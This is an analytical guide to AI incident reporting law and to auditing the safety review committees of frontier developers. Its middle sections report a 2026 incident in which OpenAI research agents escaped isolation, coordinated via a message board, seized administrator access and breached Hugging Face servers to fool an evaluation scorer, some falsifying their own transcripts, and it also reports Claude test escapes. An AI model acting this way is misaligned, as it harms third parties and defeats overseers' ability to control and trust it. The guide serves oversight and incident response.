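The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Until the incident is resolved, it must send an update at least every four weeks. It must submit its final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

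California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, once in force, will allow 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

California's definition of an incident is much narrower than the Code's. Theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to elicit that deception. A developer would usually have to report an ordinary break-in to the EU but not to California.

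A committee should not wait just because no California deadline applies. It should also define "aware" before an incident occurs, because an engineer may notice a problem weeks before an executive hears of it. The safest rule is to count the company as aware as soon as its incident responders are.

### Heron's breach

In this invented example, the model Heron has been available to vetted customers for three months. On day 0, the developer's security team learns that attackers used Heron, through a stolen customer account, to break into a European hospital group. Some of the hospitals' systems are down. The team doesn't know whether the damage is permanent or whether any patient has been hurt. The calendar assumes that the European, California and New York laws all cover Heron.

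| Day | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| 0 | The responder on call suspends the account and alerts the chair, the compliance officer and the executive |
| 1 | California report, if there is a critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 2 | EU report, if the disruption to critical infrastructure may be irreversible |
| 3 | New York report, if the developer determined on day 0 that there was a critical safety incident |
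| 5 | EU report for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 10 | EU report, if a patient died |
| 15 | EU report for serious harm to health or property, and California report for any other critical safety incident |
| 29 | The review committee's next monthly meeting |
| 30 | First EU update, if the developer reported on day 2 and the incident is unresolved |

The committee last met the day before the breach, so its next monthly meeting would come after every deadline for a first report. If the breach were discovered at a random point between meetings, a monthly committee would have about a one in six chance of meeting within the first five days and one in fifteen within the first two. On average it would meet about 15 days after the discovery, around when the longest of the EU's deadlines for a first report expires.

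The company must therefore delegate these decisions before an incident. Heron's compliance officer files a report on day 2, because nobody can yet rule out permanent damage, and corrects it later. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier to send an early, incomplete report.

The committee holds an emergency call on day 1 to decide what else to restrict. By day 12, staff have searched Heron's logs and found eight more successful attacks like the first, nine in all. The committee had expected vetted customers to make about 2,000 misuse attempts a year, of which 20 would succeed, or 5 in three months.

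If successes arrive independently at the expected rate of five per three-month period, nine or more would occur in about 7 per cent of periods. The product team could fairly say that the company has been unlucky.

The committee also has to ask whether the true rate could be above the limit of 50 a year, or 12.5 per quarter. At that rate, nine or fewer successes would occur in about one quarter in five, so the committee can't rule out that Heron is over the limit. The logs also include only the attacks that staff have found. The committee recommends limiting Heron to customers whose accounts the company has rechecked until it has tested monitoring on people who have already beaten the filter. It also changes its counting method, which had given eight small thefts and an attack on a hospital group equal weight.

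### The July 2026 attacks

OpenAI's incident began during work that customers could not see. In May and June 2026, the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models were supposed to be isolated from one another and, in many cases, from the internet, but some found a way to leave messages for other agents on an internal server and to get online. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had many chances to notice.

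| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who ran the July response did not understand the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity evaluation | Staff on call advised that stopping it was not required |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of the internal server | Staff took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
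| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an attack the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face, then the public on 21 July |

The agents found a new way out within a day of the restart. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

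Agents also attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. In a test run that day, a different unreleased model regained administrator access to the internal server using material that earlier agents had left behind. A committee that quarantines a model should therefore check for anything it left that other models could use. Finding every copy of the model is difficult too. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work that used the model family, but on 29 July it found another version still in use.

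Under the Code's five-day rule, a report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due by 25 July, five days after OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. But responders knew on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, which is arguable, a report on it would have been due by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI might have scrutinized its restart much more closely while drafting a report for a regulator.

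#### What the committee and the board did

OpenAI calls the evaluation "routine testing" and says it disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI never meant to release the model that drove the attack, so a launch review might not have covered the model.

OpenAI's directors became involved fairly quickly once the company understood what had happened. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on its new controls. Three days later, a spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) said the committee was overseeing the investigation.

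OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it would review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group and the board committee after completing its investigation. By 26 August it had reported only that its remedies and investigation had been "subject to review" through its governance processes, and described both bodies in general terms. It may have consulted the group informally before then. But if the group saw the matter only after the investigation, it couldn't have influenced which evidence staff collected or which models they stopped.

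#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was delaying its Astra model. These expensive decisions are good evidence that managers took the incident seriously.

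The most useful new rule concerns severe alerts from the systems that monitor a model's reasoning and actions. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let an evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need a reason to let it continue if the system rated the alert as severe. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

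OpenAI has also promised to clarify who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify victims and approve a restart. Its published plan does not name those people, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision made on 7 July would now go to somebody who knows what happened in May.

OpenAI's August accounts leave several other governance questions open:

- who approved the evaluations with safeguards disabled, and who approved the restart
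- when the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee first heard of the May, June and early July warnings
- what either body recommended, and whether managers accepted it
- whether and when OpenAI sent the AI Office a serious incident report

OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded to the early signals. It wrote in its technical report that they "could have" triggered a faster response, but in a blog post published the same day that they "should have", a difference that may matter in court.

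### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders in so early. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

Wijk and colleagues corrected an important part of OpenAI's first account, which said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers. They found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some agents had also worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts. A company that files a first report within days should therefore describe motives tentatively and correct that description in the later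 updates.

The investigators could not examine OpenAI's governance. OpenAI set the dates they could study, and its own investigation process and planned remedies were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They acknowledged that the need to keep companies willing to invite investigators had influenced some of their judgment calls. These limits do not make their account of the agents unreliable, but the account does not show who approved what.

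The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures may count different things. A committee can avoid much of the dispute over such figures by defining "incident" beforehand and keeping a single log from which the company draws both its public and its confidential figures.

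The Attorney General has sued both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation over safety. The members of the Safety and Security Committee belong to the Foundation, and their minutes could become evidence. Directors may be tempted to write less down, but that would make it harder for them to show that they asked the right questions.

The announcement of the suit includes no claim that OpenAI missed an SB 53 deadline. The attack caused no reported deaths or injuries, so the strongest argument for a reporting duty would be that the agents had deceived OpenAI. The state would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer.

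### Does European law cover a model under test?

In October 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, which had affected European companies, and how they had since changed their risk assessments (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). The Commission received replies on 24 November. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that officials were still assessing them. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings in December, but they could slip to January.

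The companies' best defence may be the AI Act's research exemption. Some lawyers say it covers the escapes because it extends to testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official believes happened with Hugging Face.

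The official's position makes practical sense, because otherwise a company could be fined for a harmful product but not for a more dangerous prototype that did the same damage. The position is harder to find in the text. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase normally describes a trial that a company plans outside the laboratory, so it may not apply to OpenAI's agents, which got outside against the company's intentions.

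GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, weakens the defence. It is now on the market, and if OpenAI had already released it when the evaluation ran, an exemption for work before release would be hard to apply. The exemption fits the unreleased model better. The Commission could also argue that OpenAI's risk assessment of its released models was inadequate because it left out what staff had learned from the agents in May and June.

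The timing helps OpenAI's case slightly, because the attack came weeks before the Commission could impose fines. But OpenAI's duties were already in force, and the Code covers development as well as release. A committee can't safely rely on the exemption while the law is this uncertain. It should treat an escape from a test as reportable and let the company's lawyers reserve their position in the report.

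### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's disclosure involved fewer victims and simpler attacks than OpenAI's. KultureGeek traces the three attacks that Anthropic found in its retrospective review to Irregular, an outside company that ran cybersecurity tests for Anthropic. Irregular had set up its environment wrongly, so Claude had real internet access when it should have been working in a simulation. Claude got into three organisations' systems, partly through weak passwords.

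An outside tester may be the first to have evidence that a model has escaped its test environment, and the developer's reporting period may not start until the tester passes that evidence on. A committee should require testers, by contract, to report any unexpected internet connection the same day and to let the developer stop a test remotely. It should also ask for the logs, because a tester that has misconfigured its environment may not know there is anything to report.

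Meta has disclosed that its models also hacked real systems during testing, and METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving at the major companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies log such cases systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. The log would take little effort to keep, and with it the same person would have seen both the May observation and the June alert before anyone approved the July restart.

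## Testing whether a committee does its job

OpenAI's accounts of the July attacks leave out when its Safety Advisory Group first heard of the earlier warnings, and outsiders know even less about how most other review committees work. Outsiders can read the rules that companies publish, and several groups score them. A few companies also let outsiders check whether staff follow the rules. But someone has to read a committee's records to find out whether it changes any decisions.

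### Scores for published rules

The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposed methods that developers could borrow from older high-risk industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) turned the proposal into 65 weighted criteria and applied them to twelve developers' frameworks. Risk governance makes up a quarter of the total score and covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency.

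Each criterion gets one of seven scores, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for the highest standard. A company scores lower for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it will. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind their 780 scores, so a company can identify exactly which scores it disputes.

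The median governance score was 20 per cent. Anthropic had the highest, 49 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 7 per cent.

| Criterion | Highest score | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Nine scored 0%, so the median was 0% |
| Management risk committee | G42, 90% | Meta scored 25% and the other ten 0% |
| Advisory committee | OpenAI, 90% | Meta and Naver scored 25% |
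| People who can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0% |
| Outside audit or review | G42, 90% | Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine scored 10% or less |

Developers did much better on rules for go/no-go decisions, where nine of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent. Most companies publish how they will make these decisions but don't say who will check them.

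A company that copied its peers' best provisions would score 75 per cent on governance but only 28 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but companies have not adopted them, whereas nobody yet has good methods for measuring AI risk. If so, companies have little excuse for delaying internal audit until the science improves.

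OpenAI scored 0 per cent for an executive risk officer because its framework doesn't give one executive that job, but the company does have senior people working on severe risk. In one passage, Stelling and colleagues report nine zeros for internal audit but name only seven companies and give the other five higher scores. Their governance total for OpenAI is 35 per cent in one place and 39 in another. A gap of a few points between two companies therefore means very little.

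SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but G42's two scores of 90 per cent would be more convincing if another group had given them.

Most importantly, the scores measure companies' published commitments, not their conduct. G42 received 90 per cent for outside audit because it promised one every year, and would have received the same score if no audit had taken place. xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. A company can also do more than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company does less or more than it publishes.

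Some of the scored policies have also changed. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. All twelve developers scored 0 per cent on whether they promise not to interfere with outside reviewers' findings. Anthropic's current policy lets reviewers of its Risk Reports publish anything except confidential information, so it would probably no longer score zero.

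### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The experts chose how much weight to give each of the index's 37 indicators, which cover six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

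Risk governance is one of four indicators in the grade for safety frameworks, so it has no grade of its own. Anthropic received a B- for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. A committee member will learn more from the evidence sheets the institute prepared for the graders, which compare the companies' arrangements, than from these grades.

| Company | Who decides | Audit described | Directors' role |
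|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yearly outside review of procedure | Informed of decisions; must approve some reports |
| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Outside audits of security controls | Board committee may reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | None | No board committee named |
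| Meta | Chief AI Officer | None | Oversee compliance, with no stated power over releases |
| xAI | Not specified | None | None stated |

Meta now states more clearly who approves its models. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute could not tell who sat on the "leadership team" that made this decision. Meta's April 2026 framework gives the decision to the Chief AI Officer and makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for carrying out the assessments. Google's framework has become less specific about who decides. Stelling and colleagues found that the September 2025 version replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function", and Google kept that wording in April 2026.

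The sheets contain small mistakes. For example, one sheet lists Google's Responsibility and Safety Council as two councils. The graders worked mostly from these sheets, so anyone relying on a grade for an important decision should check the company's own document.

The graders' main recommendation for OpenAI was to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. On its own, that change would give a binding vote to people the chief executive still appoints. They recommended that Google name who decides, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. Those changes would be easier to make and for outsiders to check.

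### Where the assessors differ, and what companies answer

Both groups of assessors ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, and both found that few companies describe an independent check on their decisions. The two groups disagreed about Google and Meta. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 15 per cent for governance and Google DeepMind 11 per cent, while the Future of Life Institute's graders put Google ahead of Meta on both governance and frameworks. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their scoring only written commitments, whereas other assessors also count research and model cards.

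The two assessments also differ in how they treat OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Stelling and colleagues awarded 90 per cent for having the group and 50 per cent for its ability to challenge management, because leadership can decide without it. The index's graders treated leadership's power to override the group as a central defect. The facts are the same in both, so a reader's choice between them depends on how much the group's good advice is worth when leadership can ignore it.

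Critics of both projects could object that companies may describe their governance elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from an industry body, recommends that frameworks specify oversight mechanisms "as appropriate" and treats compliance commitments as optional if other governance documents cover them. The objection has some force, because OpenAI's directors have their strongest power under the California memorandum, which Stelling and colleagues did not score. But a company can easily link to rules written elsewhere if it wants credit for them.

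The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) argues that international risk-management standards are often abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind, and change too slowly. A developer could satisfy an auditor trained on these standards and still run poor evaluations. The initiative recommends combining the standards' systematic methods with what developers have learned about frontier models.

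The index's graders also want Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers. Anthropic says in its policy that it hasn't done so because it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment, and says the best solution is for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. That answer is reasonable only if third parties get the access they need.

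Five of the nine companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answered the institute's survey for the index. xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition, did not. The replies can reveal conduct that a framework would not. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A committee that reviewed the outside results just before launch would have seen them after many employees had started using the model.

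### Checks that companies have accepted

Anthropic has agreed to more outside checking of its decisions than most developers have. About once a year it commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it can establish whether the right people approved a report and whether the board received the internal criticism with it, but not whether the report was correct. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result, so an outsider should ask who did the latest review, which decisions they sampled and what exceptions they found.

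Anthropic published the results of its own compliance review in October 2024. The review found four shortfalls, including late evaluations and weak methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Staff had also replaced an autonomy test specified in the policy, which arguably required changing the policy first. Anthropic judged that none of the four posed more than minimal risk.

Anthropic dealt with three of the four problems partly by changing the policy, for example by lengthening the interval between evaluations. For the fourth, weak testing methods, it mainly changed what staff did and began tracking such gaps. Each change may have been sensible. But an auditor should count how often a company fixes a breach by loosening the rule, because a company that always does this can eventually reach a perfect compliance record without improving its practices.

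The external review of Risk Reports goes further because the reviewer judges the reasoning. The reviewer must address whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous its analysis is, where they disagree, and what would reduce the risk. The reviewer also comments on whether Anthropic's redactions are reasonable and whether any of them are relevant to a disagreement.

Anthropic sets fairly strict conditions for choosing reviewers. They must understand how evaluations can mislead, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on companies like it for their revenue or reputation. Review staff and their managers may not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute found that payments from developers limited the independence of outside testing at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

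A full review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research and Anthropic has redacted information that matters to the overall risk. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions matter that much. This is a good rule because no single person can block that decision.

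The first condition matters now because Anthropic reached different conclusions about that threshold in its November prospectus and its system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic must have its whole next Risk Report reviewed if it applies the prospectus's conclusion, that the threshold has been met, to the models in the report and redacts the report significantly. Under the system card's conclusion, the review would be optional. The trust could avoid an argument over whether a review is required by using its own power to request one.

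A reviewer checking only procedure would probably have passed the February report on automated research, because the problem METR criticized was in the report's argument. METR's August review covered one section of a longer report, so it doesn't show whether the rest is sound.

The EU Code relies mainly on internal auditors, so a signatory can adopt the arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient without a full outside audit every year. Signatories must keep their records for at least ten years, so an official could examine a decision even after the people involved had left the company.

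Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must examine the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was cut from the RAISE Act during negotiations. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes this to heavy industry influence, though it exempts Anthropic and OpenAI from its criticism of the lobbying in Illinois.

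The law leaves the content of a framework largely to the company, so a weak framework could pass a compliance audit. Examining internal controls is a more promising way to judge a committee. A control that is documented but not carried out is a defect, however good the documentation, and an auditor can discover it by asking for the committee's minutes.

### Evidence from older industries

Banks provide the best data on whether stronger risk governance goes with fewer disasters. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength of risk controls at large American bank holding companies. The score was based partly on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was compared with the chief executive, how often the board's risk committee met, and whether its independent members had banking experience. Banks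 that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

The comparison gives some support to scoring companies from public documents, since the bank index relied largely on company filings. It also suggests looking at pay and seniority, which the AI scores mostly ignore. But cautious banks may both appoint strong risk officers and make safer loans, in which case the officers don't cause the safer loans. Banks also suffer losses every quarter, so researchers can compare many institutions over many years. There are few frontier developers, and testing their committees statistically would require waiting for an unacceptable number of catastrophes.

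A better way to test a committee is to send it a fake proposal that it should reject, as the US Government Accountability Office did with medical ethics boards in 2009. Like a review committee, an ethics board decides whether to approve a proposal before it can cause harm. The office invented a company and a surgical gel, then sent three commercial boards a plan for testing the gel on people. Two rejected the plan as unsafe, and one approved it. Reading the boards' written procedures alone would not have shown which one would fail.

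Three boards are far too few to estimate how often ethics boards fail. Companies pay commercial boards to review their proposals and can take their business elsewhere, which gives the boards a reason to be lenient. A developer's committee has no outside customers, but its members also depend on the company whose models they review.

Aviation is the closest match for AI committee members, who judge their own employer's product. American regulators let some Boeing employees certify parts of its aircraft on the government's behalf. A 2020 congressional investigation of the 737 MAX crashes cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey of these employees. Among those who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. They had formal legal authority, which members of an AI committee lack, and many still perceived pressure. An auditor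 can put the same two questions to committee members anonymously if the committee is large enough that answers can't be traced to individuals.

Outside regulators can also yield to cost pressure. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to shut down early for an inspection, but the commission let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had driven much of the decision. One case can't show how common this is, but when a committee has considered and rejected a delay, auditors can usefully ask who raised the cost of waiting and whether anyone compared it with the risk.

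### What to ask for

A director can usually demand all of a committee's records, the AI Office can require a signatory's documentation, and an Illinois auditor will need enough access to judge the company's controls. Each could work in this order:

1. List the decisions the committee should have seen, using deployment logs, training plans, incident alerts and changes to models' permissions. Don't start from the committee's agendas, because they omit whatever bypassed it.
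2. Compare the list with the agendas and ask about every gap.
3. Choose some decisions at random, then add the hardest ones, such as scores just under a threshold, urgent launches and any restart after an incident.
4. Collect the records for each decision and put them in order of time.
5. Interview the people who ran the tests separately from those who approved the release. Include somebody who disagreed or has since left.
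6. Check whether the conditions the committee set actually came into force.
7. Report to the independent directors before the executives can edit the findings.

The random sample has to be big enough to catch changes that bypassed the committee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gave its models new tools or customers 60 times in a year and that the committee never saw six of those changes. An auditor who checked 20 of the 60 at random would miss all six about 8 per cent of the time. Checking 30 would reduce that to about 1 per cent.

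| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent to members, with dates and model versions | Whether members had time to read them, and whether staff tested the model they released | A short review may be enough for a minor update |
| Minutes and members' notes | Which questions members asked, and whether anybody answered | Someone may have tidied the minutes afterwards |
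| Dissents | Whether disagreement reached the person who decided | Having none may mean agreement or fear |
| Recommendations beside the executives' decisions | How often executives overrule the committee, and why | Executives may sometimes be right |
| Conditions and follow-up | Whether the committee's requests had any effect | Staff may meet a condition on paper only |
| Delays and reversed decisions | Whether new evidence can change the committee's mind | Problems that staff fix early leave no delay |
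| Staff complaints and monitoring alerts | What the committee could have known | The warning may look obvious only afterwards |

Auditors can often learn more from drafts than from final versions. If a risk was rated high in an early draft but moderate in the version the committee received, the auditor should ask what evidence arrived in between. New evidence may justify the lower rating, but if only the launch date changed, the committee was relying on a rating that had been lowered without good reason.

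An auditor can also compare the committee's predictions with what happened. In the invented example, Heron's committee predicted about five successful attacks in three months, and staff found nine. One wrong forecast is forgivable, but a committee that underestimated the danger on seven of its last eight models has a bias it ought to correct. An auditor can't make this comparison if the committee writes only "risk acceptable", which is a good reason for directors to insist on numbers where staff can estimate them.

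### Signs that a committee only ratifies

An approval rate of 100 per cent does not by itself show whether a committee is diligent. Suppose a committee has recommended all 20 of the models it reviewed, without conditions. If a diligent committee would object to 15 per cent of models, it would approve all 20 only about 4 per cent of the time, so the record looks suspicious. If a diligent committee would object to only 5 per cent, it would approve all 20 about 36 per cent of the time. An auditor therefore needs to read the cases to judge how many deserved an objection.

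The refusal rate can also understate a committee's influence. Zico Kolter has said that his committee at OpenAI delayed models far more often through its questions than through formal requests, so a count of formal refusals would have missed most of those delays. A committee that wants to look strict could also raise its rate by refusing a few models that nobody was in a hurry to release.

Several other patterns are more worrying:

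- The announcement has a fixed date before members receive the test results.
- Members get a long report the evening before they must decide, and this happens with most launches.
- The minutes record presentations but hardly any questions, or use the same wording for very different models.
- The committee changes a threshold in the meeting at which a model would otherwise exceed it.
- Conditions expire without anyone checking them.
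- Members learn about incidents from the news or from a colleague's message, and not from the person responsible for telling them.

Any one of these could have an innocent explanation. For instance, members may get only a night to read because the company urgently needs to release a fix. The auditor should look for the same pattern across ordinary launches and ask what the committee would have needed to say no.

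Directors can also test the committee directly, as American investigators tested the ethics boards. With the chair's agreement, an auditor could prepare a practice case about an invented model and hide two or three serious faults in it, such as results from an older version or a safeguard that testers never attacked. The members should know that practice cases happen, but not which faults to look for. The auditor should never plant faults in the case for a real release, because they could affect a real decision.

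A cheaper test is to have two or three outside experts review an old case. The auditor gives them the case papers with the outcome removed, then compares their recommendation with the committee's. The experts will sometimes be wrong, and they won't know everything the members knew about the company. But if they repeatedly ask for evidence the committee never requested, the directors have a specific problem to fix before the next launch.
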